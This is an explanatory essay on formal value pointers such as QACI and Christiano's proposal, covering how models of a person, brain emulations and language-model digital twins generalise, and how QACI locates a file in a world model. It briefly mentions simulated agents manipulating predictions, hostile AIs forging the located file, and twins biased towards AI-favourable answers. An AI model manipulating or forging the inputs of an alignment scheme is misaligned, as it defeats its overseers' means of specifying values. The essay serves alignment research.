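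A wrong answer to a question the person was never asked may also look normal. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to simulate their surroundings, notes that several models can fit the observed data perfectly and still give completely different counterfactual predictions. When a query is far from anything in the data, a model's output can be coherent but causally wrong, which the survey calls "counterfactual hallucination". In the woman's case, the shorter program would write its choice of plan in her usual style, with her usual spelling mistakes, so a reader might have no reason to doubt it.

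### The same person at the same moment

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three kinds of question: what will happen, what would happen if you intervened, and what would have happened on one particular occasion if something had been different. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that answers to the earlier kinds don't in general determine answers to the later ones. Pearl answers the third kind, a counterfactual, by inferring the hidden circumstances from what happened, changing the action, and running the same mechanism forward. QACI's procedure for a counterfactual query follows much the same steps.

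*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that unlimited data about what happens under each action cannot determine what would have happened on one occasion under a different action. Its main example is a boat in a hidden current. A model can learn from many trips where each heading leads on average, but it cannot learn from those trips alone where the boat would have ended up on a particular day if it had taken another heading in the same current, because each trip follows only one heading.

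Two possible worlds can produce the same data but differ in what another action would have produced. Suppose *U* is a hidden number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One action always produces the outcome *U*. The other action also produces *U* in the first world, but produces 1 − *U* in the second. In both worlds, each action gives outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data look the same. But if the first action produced 0.9, the other would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

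If *U* is the woman's mood one morning and the two actions are two different questions, nobody who asks her the first can find out how she would have answered the second in the same mood. A formal value pointer can usually tolerate this, because both 0.9 and 0.1 are answers she would give on some mornings. If some of those answers are unacceptable, the designer should choose another person or not rely on a single morning. Her missing disposition is a more serious problem, because the shorter program gives an answer she would never give.

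Assumptions about physics can partly make up for the missing data. *Counterfactual World Models* shows that if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces for a short time, changing the action shifts the outcome by almost the same amount whatever the disturbance was. You can therefore estimate the counterfactual outcome by adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the observed outcome. On four simulated systems, the model explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes with this correction, up from 38–46%, without retraining. The correction can fail when the outcome jumps suddenly, as in a collision, or when the disturbance changes how strongly the action works. Both are likely when a person thinks for a week, since one sentence can reverse a decision and a bad mood can make an argument less persuasive.

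### A whole universe to describe one person

The two programs in the example describe the woman directly, so someone has to write in each of her dispositions. The physical program that Christiano worried about in 2011 describes the whole universe instead. It needs a bridge rule and an address that specifies where and when to look.

The address may be short. If you divide the observable universe and its history into cells at the Planck scale, the smallest scale at which known physics is usually thought to make sense, you get about 10^246 cells. Specifying one of them takes about 820 bits.

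The woman's own record is long by comparison. A million characters of English might compress to about a million bits, and a program of roughly that length could list every character. The list would match every recorded answer but be useless for a new question. If the laws, starting conditions, address and bridge rule took 10,000 bits in total, the physical program would be 990,000 bits shorter than the list.

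This would help the pointer. The woman's disposition to consult others follows from the state of her brain, and the physical program gets that state from the laws and starting conditions. The program needs no extra bits to include the disposition, and would probably need some to leave it out. But Christiano's worry assumes a deterministic universe. If the laws leave some outcomes to chance, the program must also specify the outcomes that led to this particular woman, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

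The physical program can also fail on new questions, because it has no obvious place to insert them. Every recorded question already occurs in the simulated universe, so the shortest program may ignore its input and replay what the woman typed in real life. It would match the record perfectly, but it would respond to a new question with whatever she typed next, even if that was unrelated. To do better, the program needs a rule for how a new input changes the physical world, such as which pixels on her screen to alter. That rule makes the program longer without improving its match to the record.

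QACI's definition already includes such a rule, so its hypotheses only need to supply a world to apply it in. Christiano's recipe has to find a program that handles new inputs properly, and then give the person centuries to think in surroundings that never existed. A description of the whole universe doesn't separate her from her real surroundings, so the worry is serious for Christiano's recipe. For QACI, a short description of the universe is mostly an advantage, although *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a danger that agents inside simulated universes might deliberately manipulate the predictions.

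### Why not infer the person's values instead?

Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine her values. So a designer can't avoid the problem of unasked questions by working out the woman's values from her behaviour alone and giving those to the AI directly.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour, or policy, is π = *p*(*R*). They assume that the AI knows π perfectly, so it knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

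Suppose a man always chooses tea over coffee. You could explain this by saying that he likes tea and is good at getting what he likes. But these explanations fit equally well:

- He wants nothing at all, and his planner simply makes him choose tea.
- He gets a reward for doing whatever he in fact does, and he pursues that reward perfectly.
- He hates tea, and his planner always chooses what he hates most.

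A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong show that in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are among the shortest, because adding a few bits to a description of the behaviour produces one. You can also reverse any sensible explanation by changing the sign of the reward function and making the planner seek the lowest score. If the reversal takes five extra bits, the prior odds for the sensible explanation are only 32 to 1, and no observation of behaviour can improve them. An AI that accepted the reversed explanation would try to give the man whatever he likes least.

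Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are biased and by how much. This is less convincing, because the shortest program for human behaviour might itself use something like desires and plans, and then the sensible explanation could be about as short as any other. The reversed explanation would still be a problem, because it is nearly as short and fits all the same behaviour.

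Formal value pointers avoid this problem by relying on what a person would say. All the explanations of the tea drinker predict the same behaviour, including what he would say if someone asked him what he wanted and gave him a long time to think. He can decide which of his choices were mistakes, so the definition doesn't have to separate his reward function from his planner. MetaEthical.AI does separate them, and its preference for explanations that make people look rational is an example of what Mindermann and Armstrong call a "normative assumption", which observation alone cannot supply.

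A designer who asks the person about their values instead of inferring them still needs to know how the person would behave in situations that never occurred. Mindermann and Armstrong assumed this knowledge, but a pointer has to obtain it. They also cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as question order. A pointer therefore has to fix the wording and order of the questions, and another wording might lead to different values.

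### What kind of data would help?

More varied data would eliminate many of the wrong programs. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that the diversity of the training data sets the limit on how well a system can generalize to new physical situations, and that a better design or more computing power only helps the system approach that limit. The same may well be true of models of a person.

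Testing a program on random questions can miss rare errors. A program that is wrong about 1% of questions has less than a 1% chance of answering 500 random questions without a mistake, but one that is wrong about only one question in a million has a 99% chance of answering 10,000 without a mistake. The questions that matter most to a formal value pointer, such as how to score an AI's possible actions, rarely come up in ordinary life.

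Choosing questions on which the programs disagree is more efficient. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) recommends that, when any two world models have diverged, we look for an observation or intervention for which their predictions differ by more than some threshold. Suppose the shorter program gives a 99% chance that the woman will choose a plan by herself, and the longer one gives a 1% chance. Each time she asks to consult others, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the longer program. Three such answers almost cancel the shorter program's million-to-one lead, and a fourth makes the longer program about 90 times as probable as the shorter one.

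Someone first has to find where the programs disagree, which is difficult because there are infinitely many of them. But QACI's designers could at least run the person's week for real, with a readable question in place of the random file, and add the answers to the data. A trial like this isn't possible for Christiano's recipe, because it involves centuries of thought.

Data from inside the brain could reveal what the woman's behaviour doesn't. A participant in the discussion of *Formalize the meaning of "a value system for a physicalist agent"* contrasted "black box" descriptions of an agent, which use its observed behaviour, with "white box" descriptions, which use its source code. The participant expected that the final solution would not be entirely white box, because they thought it far too risky to require a complete brain emulation before giving an AI its values.

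Partial brain data might distinguish two programs that agree on every typed answer. If the correct program predicts each brain measurement better by 0.01 bits, 2,000 measurements make up for a 20-bit disadvantage. A scan of the brain's structure might be better still. A programmer can read a branch of code that has never run, and a good enough scan might similarly reveal a disposition that the woman has never had occasion to show.

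No kind of data would rule out the program that replays her history, because it would reproduce a brain scan or a rehearsal as accurately as a transcript. The designer has to exclude that program in the definition, as QACI does by specifying which file to change.

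## How much physical detail does a model of one person need?

Nobody can list every atom in a person's head, so any model we build of a person will leave something out. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that even small errors could be disastrous, because slight physical changes to the brain can transform a person's beliefs and morals. A small dose of LSD can convince people that they can fly, and losing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can make them coldly utilitarian.

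Many alignment researchers think human values are fragile, meaning that a hand-written list that omits one important value could lead to a terrible future. Formal value pointers are meant to replace the list. The post argues that if minds are just as fragile, a simplified model of a brain may be no safer than the list. It mentions Christiano's recipe as a proposal with this problem.

Some of the examples are weak. The post also claims that magnetic tampering with the amygdala can turn someone into a would-be serial killer. A commenter who looked for evidence found only an experiment in which magnetic fields made seizures in rats more frequent. Another commenter noted that even for well-known kinds of brain damage, nobody can predict very well how a particular patient will be affected. Still, it is hard to deny that drugs and injuries can change people's moral judgement.

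### Which errors would the data reveal?

Christiano replied in the post's comments that this sensitivity "seems to make it easier to specify a person precisely, not harder". If a slightly wrong model behaves very differently from the person, it will make bad predictions, and the record will soon rule it out. Flipping random bits in a computer's memory also ruins the computer, but that doesn't make an undisturbed computer harder to predict. He added that how a brain physically represents things makes little difference to such predictions.

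This answers the post's examples well, since a model in which the person believes they can fly will probably produce an odd statement before long. Suppose an error halves the probability that a model gives to each of the person's answers. After 20 answers, the model's likelihood relative to a correct model's has fallen by a factor of about a million. If the error lowers the probability of each answer by only one part in 10,000, the same drop takes about 140,000 answers. An error that affects only questions nobody has asked has no effect on the model's likelihood.

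The post's author later answered that evolution made brains robust only against problems that animals encounter, such as ageing and internal bleeding. A digital copy could undergo changes that evolution didn't prepare it for. Its makers might scan the brain at the wrong level of detail or connect the copy wrongly to its surroundings. A model built from behaviour might match the person perfectly so far, then act unpredictably in a new environment. Christiano's reply doesn't address this problem, and his proposal is especially exposed to it because the person would spend centuries thinking in surroundings that nobody has ever experienced. QACI is less exposed because it involves an ordinary week in the person's own room.

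Christiano also argued that the goal should be something like "do whatever it is that people want", with instructions to ask people when the time comes, and that such a goal is much less fragile than a description of values. An imperfect copy of someone may still consult others, so its mistakes need not end up in the final goal. But this safeguard fails if the model does not accurately reproduce the person's disposition to consult.

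The essay that compared a formal value pointer to a count of primes makes a different objection, that every simplification in a model of a moral thinker is a hidden ethical choice. A modeller might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and less able to think clearly. But our capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes us care about other people. A modeller who decides whether to include hunger is therefore deciding what matters to ethics, perhaps without noticing.

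More data can't settle that choice if the aim is to find out what the person would think under ideal conditions, because someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. If the aim is to predict what the person would actually write next week, nobody has to make that choice, because a correct model includes whether they would eat lunch. So the objection is strong against Christiano's favourable environment and weaker against QACI, although an AI that approximates QACI's answer still has to decide what it can safely ignore.

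### Physics that a brain can ignore

Physicists often ignore small details, and they have a theory of when this is safe. An effective theory describes a system accurately within some range of sizes or energies without describing what happens outside it. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that we already have one that covers everything in daily life, including brains. This theory, which he calls the Core Theory, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, restricted to places where gravity is fairly weak.

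Such a theory has a cutoff energy and doesn't describe particles that collide with more energy than that. Unknown physics above the cutoff can still affect what happens below it, but only through extra terms in the equations. In a simple example, the size of the first extra term relative to the main ones is roughly the energy involved divided by the cutoff. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10^11 electron volts per particle. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electron volts, so with 10^11 electron volts as the cutoff, the ratio for chemistry is about one in 28 billion.

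Effective field theories have an advantage over older theories because they specify their own limits. Newton's law of gravity did not, and astronomers had to find out where it failed by watching Mercury. The advantage depends on the assumptions that the world obeys quantum mechanics and relativity and that distant events don't influence each other directly. Carroll describes these assumptions as well tested and does not call the argument a proof.

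Unknown particles are unlikely to affect a person's body noticeably. If a new particle can affect electrons, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles should be able to create it, and such experiments have ruled out unknown light particles that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos do. About 10^21 neutrinos pass through a person's body in a lifetime, and only about one of them interacts with it. A new force could have at most 10^-27 times the strength of electromagnetism at a distance of one micrometre, which is smaller than a typical human cell.

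If Carroll is right, a hypothesis class can lack the final theory of physics and still contain an accurate model of a person. Any world model that agrees with the Core Theory at low energies is accurate enough. However, QACI's hypotheses start at the beginning of a universe, and Carroll's argument explicitly excludes the early universe. A hypothesis that starts with the Earth as it was last year would avoid this problem, but it would need an enormous number of bits to specify where everything was.

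Carroll also says that understanding atoms doesn't help much with psychology. The Core Theory implies that nothing below it matters to a brain, but it doesn't establish how much of the detail above it, from molecules to whole cells, a model can leave out.

### From atoms to neurons

A model of one person might need to include the person's atoms if the brain is a quantum computer, as the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested. An ordinary computer might then take exponentially longer to simulate it. Quantum computers rely on superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a superposition could last in a neuron.

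When a neuron fires, roughly a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides of the membrane at once, about 10 nanometres apart. Every collision with a water molecule or another ion carries away information about which side an ion is on, and this destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. Tegmark estimated that this takes about 10^-20 seconds in firing neurons and 10^-13 seconds in the tiny tubes inside cells where Penrose thought quantum computing might happen. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long.

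*Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review by physicists, calls these estimates conservative. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, agree that decoherence rules out the model Penrose developed with Stuart Hameroff, but object that Tegmark's calculations cover particular cases and can't refute every quantum theory of the brain. Their objection is fair, but any other quantum mechanism would have to survive vastly longer in a warm, wet brain than the ones Tegmark studied.

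A classical model of a person could still need to include every molecule. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that how much detail a model needs depends on "scale separation". A system has scale separation when its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at a much smaller scale. Computers have it, so you can emulate an old games console by tracking its bits, without simulating the currents in its chips. But you can't predict the large swirls in turbulent water without following the small ones, because turbulence lacks scale separation.

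Whether brains are more like computers or more like turbulent water is an empirical question, and Sandberg and Bostrom list scale separation as an assumption. They describe eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the experts favoured levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of neurons that send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. Level 5 adds the ion channels and currents that produce the spikes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters. Two participants thought a cruder model might be enough, and two thought that at least the first emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes.

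In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, one of the participants, said that the resulting report concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and neglected system identification, the problem of working out what goes on inside a black box. He considered that problem fundamental to deciding how much detail a model needs. Christiano's recipe relies on the universal prior to solve a very similar problem.

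### The same brain twice

Even a perfect model of a brain would not reproduce exactly what the brain does next. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues showed this in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), using a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, the connections between neurons. In a living brain, a spike arriving at a synapse between two cells of one common type may trigger the release of a chemical signal only about 10% of the time. The simulation included this randomness, which comes from heat jostling molecules.

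The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice from that point, with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, no significant trace of the shared starting point remained.

The researchers then fixed the random numbers to remove noise from the simulation and added one extra spike in one neuron. The two runs again diverged completely, although more slowly. Even a tiny current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect. The network is chaotic in the technical sense, because it amplifies tiny differences until they change the entire detailed pattern.

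But the pattern of individual spikes may not matter. In a simpler simulated network in *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), skipping a single spike made the detailed state diverge exponentially fast, but the network almost immediately made up for the loss with one extra spike, and the average firing rate barely changed. Nolte and colleagues also found that a weak signal like those from the senses could briefly overcome the chaos in their simulated cortex and produce spikes reliable to the millisecond. So a coarse description can stay accurate long after a detailed one has become useless, which would help a designer who wants to leave out detail.

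A modeller still has to get the amount of chaos right. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024), a simulated column of cortex with 77,169 neurons became less chaotic when its neurons started their spikes more abruptly. A model with crude neurons might therefore have the right average activity but be far too variable or not variable enough.

Small disturbances to neurons do sometimes affect behaviour, although a simulation of 31,346 rat neurons doesn't show that human decisions are random. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. People's moral judgments also vary over time. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, then asked them again six to eight days later with only the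 characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed. In 14% of cases, people switched between thinking that someone should sacrifice the one person and thinking that they shouldn't. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8% for a dilemma about an organ transplant to 20% for one about gas.

The dilemmas are hard on purpose, but the answers were about as stable as in earlier studies that used other measures of moral judgement. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Even so, "what this person would say" often has no single correct answer, and a model that always gave the same answer would be wrong about the person.

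Sandberg and Bostrom more sensibly suggest that a model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original person might have done. By this standard, a formal value pointer should refer to a probability distribution over answers, and the designer must specify how to turn that distribution into a goal. QACI's formulas already spread weight over many worlds and many later states of the world, so they can accommodate such a distribution. Christiano's recipe relies on a single program and would need an extra rule if that program made random choices.

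One possible rule is to take a majority vote. If everyone in the experiment had the same fixed chance of giving their less usual answer, a reversal rate of 14% would mean that they gave their usual answer about 92% of the time. The majority of 15 independent runs of the same person would differ from that person's usual answer only about four times in a million. Voting removes noise, but it makes a biased model worse. If a model gave the person's usual answer only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 runs would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

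### Small errors over centuries

Small errors in the model can build up when a pointer specifies a long deliberation. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model's probabilities for the outcome of the next week of thinking are always within 0.1 percentage points of the person's. After ten weeks, the difference can be at most one percentage point. After a century, or about 5,200 weeks, the limit is above 100 points, so it no longer constrains the difference.

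That is the worst case, and the actual result depends on whether thinking corrects mistakes or adds to them. Suppose opinions are measured on a line, and each week the model drifts 0.01 units further than the person would. If nothing corrects the drift, the gap after a century is 52 units. If reconsidering old conclusions removes a tenth of the existing gap each week, the gap never exceeds 0.1 units.

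Nobody knows which of these is closer to what a person would do over several centuries of reflection. One guess is that nearly everyone would converge on similar values if they were rational enough. If that's right, reflection would correct errors in the model, and the model wouldn't need to be very accurate, because a somewhat different person would end up with much the same values. If reflection would instead take different people in different directions, the model would need to be far more accurate.

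QACI limits the problem by starting every new question at the beginning of the same week, so errors in the brain's physical state have only a week to grow. Those errors can carry over to another week only through the written answers, which other copies can check. But the copies all have the same biases, so a mistake that seems reasonable to one will probably seem reasonable to the rest.

### What brain models can do so far

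*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent survey of brain models. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you ask about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there isn't one. A pointer that depends on the person's answers to new questions would therefore be much safer with an emulation.

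No such thing exists for a human being, and the results so far come mostly from very small animals:

- Models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body.
- Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and models built on that wiring predict how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming.
- Models of larval zebrafish reproduce the way the fish turns to follow a moving scene, and models of particular circuits correctly predict some of the activity that controls its eyes.
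- In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons.
- In humans, researchers have mapped about a cubic millimetre as well, but they have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

The fly results suggest that a wiring diagram with simple neurons captures a good deal of what a brain does, but the behaviours tested, feeding and grooming, are ones every fly shares. Sandberg and Bostrom treat behaviour typical of a species as an easier target than the behaviour of one individual, for which the model has to resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other. A formal value pointer needs a model of the individual, because a model of what humans generally do would not show what this particular person would decide.

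Wiring alone may not be enough for that. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, and that many different settings of the same model often fit recordings of a brain's activity. Data on both the structure and activity of the same individual are exceptionally rare. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with enough resolution to distinguish individual cells and spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. They still call the question of which biological details matter "central" and "unresolved", 17 years after Sandberg and Bostrom published their study. They plan to find out in worms, fish and flies first, by measuring everything in the same animal and seeing which details a faithful model needs.

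Size is a further obstacle. An image of an entire human brain detailed enough to trace its wiring would take up at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Defining a formal value pointer doesn't require an emulation, but without one, nobody can directly check how much detail a person's considered judgement depends on. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo about timelines, mentions that emulations might one day provide a "ground truth" for human values, but sets that possibility aside.

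### Models learned from a person's answers

Some models of individual people already in use don't simulate the brain. A "digital twin" is a language model given a lot of information about one person and used to predict how that person would answer questions. In 2024, Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. A later project, Twin-2K-500, gave language models more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions and reported a similar figure of 88%.

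Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the second set of twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods, and 1,784 people took part. Each twin answered the same questions as its human. The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average error, where the error is the gap between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. For example, if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.83.

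| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The first row shows why an accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. Twins given a person's answers to hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and economic choices were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographic details such as age, income and religion. The correlations show that the extra answers did help the twins tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were closer to what the same language model said with no personal information than to what the people they represented said.

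The problem doesn't seem to be a shortage of information, since a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Peng and colleagues also tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they found was 0.232. These results show only that the models of 2025, used in one way, didn't get much out of a record of someone's answers. The record may still contain enough information to predict them.

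An average score can also hide differences in how people and twins arrive at their answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore tests whether the items in a 44-question personality inventory relate to the underlying traits the same way in twins as in humans. If they don't, the same agreeableness score, for example, may mean different things for a person and a twin.

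The twins' mistakes were also systematic. Their answers varied less than the humans' in 154 of the 164 outcomes, so they would be a poor source for the distribution of answers that a pointer needs. The twins tended to give more socially acceptable answers and to show knowledge that their humans lacked. Their answers also expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to let algorithms make hiring decisions, and a general view of technology as a safe tool under human control. A designer who used such a twin to decide how an AI should behave would get answers more favourable to AI than the real person's, and a majority vote among many copies would not remove that bias. We don't know whether long reflection would correct the bias or make it worse, because these tests used surveys and short experiments, and none of them gave a person or a twin even a week to think about one question.

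## Can stored data be located in a world model that is coarse or wrong?

QACI finds a person through a random file on their computer, so a hypothesis about the world has to contain that file in a form a program can find.

### Why point at data?

An earlier scheme, PreDCA, searches the universe for the agent that launched the AI. Leake wanted more assurance that such a search would return the user and not a nearby fly or the process of evolution, and decided to look for strings of bits instead. A copy of a file either matches the original in every bit or it doesn't, while it is hard to say exactly where a person ends or how many impurities a diamond can have and still be a diamond.

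A long match is also very unlikely to be a coincidence. Leake and Persson require the random file to be longer than 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes. Trying every decoding program of up to 10,000 bits on each of the 10^246 Planck-scale cells in the observable universe's history would take fewer than 2^10,822 attempts, each with less than one chance in 2^(2^31) of producing the file by accident.

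So if a hypothesis contains the file, it almost certainly contains it for a reason. But a coarse or false hypothesis may not contain the file.

### A file in a coarse world

A grid of live and dead cells can store the eight bits 1010 0110 in two 2×2 blocks, with one bit per cell. A coarse model records only the number of live cells in each block, which is 2 and 2. There are six ways to place two live cells in a block, so 36 patterns give the same counts. The counts therefore don't identify the stored bits, and a program could recover them from the counts only if it already contained the missing information.

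Now suppose each bit takes up a whole block, with four live cells for a 1 and none for a 0. The file fills eight blocks, and the coarse model records 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0. You can read the file exactly from these counts, even though the model is just as coarse as before.

Redundancy also helps when a model is slightly wrong. If a model gets 1% of cells wrong at random, a file of 2^31 bits stored with one cell per bit would contain about 21 million errors. Storing each bit in a 3×3 block and taking a majority vote would reduce that to about 26. A decoding program could correct the remaining errors with a list of their positions, which would add about 800 bits to its length, compared with about 170 million bits to correct 21 million errors.

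The correction also slightly damages the question that the simulated person sees, because if a program flips 26 bits when it reads the file, the program that writes a new question has to flip the same 26 bits. This hardly matters, because Leake and Persson's opening question is a short sentence such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with a huge number of zeros, and the damage would almost certainly fall in the padding. With 21 million errors, the sentence would probably have two or three wrong letters, but a person could still read it.

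Real memory has this kind of redundancy. A cell of DRAM, a computer's main memory, stores one bit as a whole number of electrons on a capacitor. *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (2026) explains that when the energy needed to add an electron is small compared with the thermal energy, the cell can hold many different numbers of electrons. Many of these numbers represent the same bit.

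The charge also leaks. According to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), a DRAM cell loses its data within milliseconds to seconds, so industry standards require the computer to refresh each cell every 64 milliseconds. At each refresh, the hardware reads the drifting charge as a 0 or a 1 and writes back a clean charge for that value. A model that records only a 0 or a 1 for each cell therefore keeps all the data that the computer's software uses.

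A model that recorded only the average charge of every thousand neighbouring cells would lose the file, just as the block counts did. How precise the model must be also depends on the hardware. A flash memory cell that stores four bits has to distinguish 16 levels of charge, so it needs a more precise model than a cell that stores one bit. Designers who doubt that their hypothesis class contains a precise enough model could choose cruder hardware. They could even paint the file on a wall in one-millimetre squares, one per bit, and 2^31 bits would cover about 2,100 square metres.

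### How QACI finds the file

Leake and Persson's location function goes through pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. *f* splits a world-state ω into the blob *b* and a string τ, which is meant to hold everything else. *g* builds a world-state from a blob and τ, and *f* must be able to read back any blob that *g* inserts. In the toy grid, *f* could return 10100110 and a description of all the other cells, and *g* could return the same grid with 11110000 in the two blocks.

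The contribution of each pair is

*K*(*f*, *g*) × δ(ω) × the average, over all possible blobs *b*′, of *S*(ω, *g*(*b*′, τ)) / *R*,

where *K* is a simplicity weight, δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state, *S* measures how much history the original and altered worlds share, and *R* is the time *g* takes to insert the blob plus the time *f* takes to read it back.

The conditions on the programs *f* and *g* are weaker than they look, because the formula doesn't require *g* to rebuild the original world when given the original blob. *f* could leave τ empty, and *g* could return a dead grid containing only the blob. This pair is short and passes the test, but the world it produces doesn't contain the person who is supposed to answer.

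**Similar pasts.** The term *S* counts against such a pair. It is the sum, over all earlier states, of the state's weight times the weights of the original and altered worlds as its successors. A nearly empty world shares almost no history with ours. A world that differs only in one random file could share everything up to the moment the computer generated the file, provided the random bits came from a quantum process that could have turned out differently.

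This doesn't work if the hypothesis is deterministic. A deterministic universe goes through a single sequence of states, and a state with a different file is almost certainly not in that sequence. *S* is then zero for practically every altered blob, so an edit that changes only the file scores no better than one that also scrambles the user's brain. Coarse physics causes a milder problem. It treats worlds that differ in fine detail as the same, so an edit can disturb that detail without penalty.

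**Simplicity.** The weight *K* counts only once any information that *f* and *g* share. Each extra bit divides the weight by about four, which heavily penalizes an *f* that contains the file itself, since the file has more than two billion bits. False physics can make a memory chip harder to describe. If defining a charged cell takes 50 extra bits under a wrong theory, the pair's weight falls by a factor of about 10^30.

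**Running time.** Dividing by *R* favours coarse models because they contain less to read. If the programs take 10^20 steps in a coarse model and 10^30 in a detailed one, the coarse model gains a factor of 10^10. This is equivalent to about 17 bits of program length, so a modest difference in simplicity can outweigh it.

For each pair, the function keeps only the matching world-states with the highest weight. Weights decrease with time, so this is meant to select the earliest match, from before an AI could fill the future with forged copies of the blob.

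The weight of a state also depends on the probability of its branch of the universe. Suppose 100 quantum events happen before the file appears, each with two possible outcomes, of 60% and 40% probability, and none of them affects the file. Of the 2^100 resulting states, the function keeps only the one in which every event had its more likely outcome. That state has 0.6^100 of the total weight, or about 7 × 10^-23. It is also atypical, since about 40 of the events would normally have had the less likely outcome.

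A coarse model that ignores these events has only one state, which has all the weight. Leake and Persson hope that the weight of our own world-state is not exponentially small, and in this example the coarse model meets that condition better than the exact one. Leake admits that he is not very confident in how the physics part of the scheme currently fits together.

**The shared location prior.** QACI has to find several files, so Leake and Persson let the searches share a piece of information ξ, such as instructions for extracting a particular laptop's memory from physics. Suppose those instructions take 5,000 bits, and the date and memory range of each file take another 200. Four separate searches would need 20,800 bits in total, but with shared instructions they need 5,800. If a false theory represents memory strangely but consistently, the same instructions still work for every file.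 If it represents the question and the answer differently, each needs its own instructions, and sharing saves nothing.

Leake doesn't expect every search to succeed. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which describes an earlier version of the scheme, predicts that a program made to extract data from one world will return "garbage" from the immense majority of other worlds. Leake hopes the correct cases will produce a strong enough signal to outweigh the noise, and the sketch lists the opposite result as a way the scheme could fail.

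Random errors might cancel out when QACI averages the scores, but deliberate forgeries wouldn't. Leake asks for someone with a better grasp of physics to work out whether, under many-worlds, hostile alien AIs could forge any blob the designers could create. QACI depends on physics here, because the answer determines whether an exact match is good evidence that the search has found the right place.

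### Which world contains the file?

A designer who doesn't want to choose a theory of physics could replace the separate hypotheses with one universal program that runs every computation. A single address in that program's run would then specify the laws of physics, the date and the laptop. Leake calls this "all claw, no world", where the claw is the part of a hypothesis that locates you within a world.

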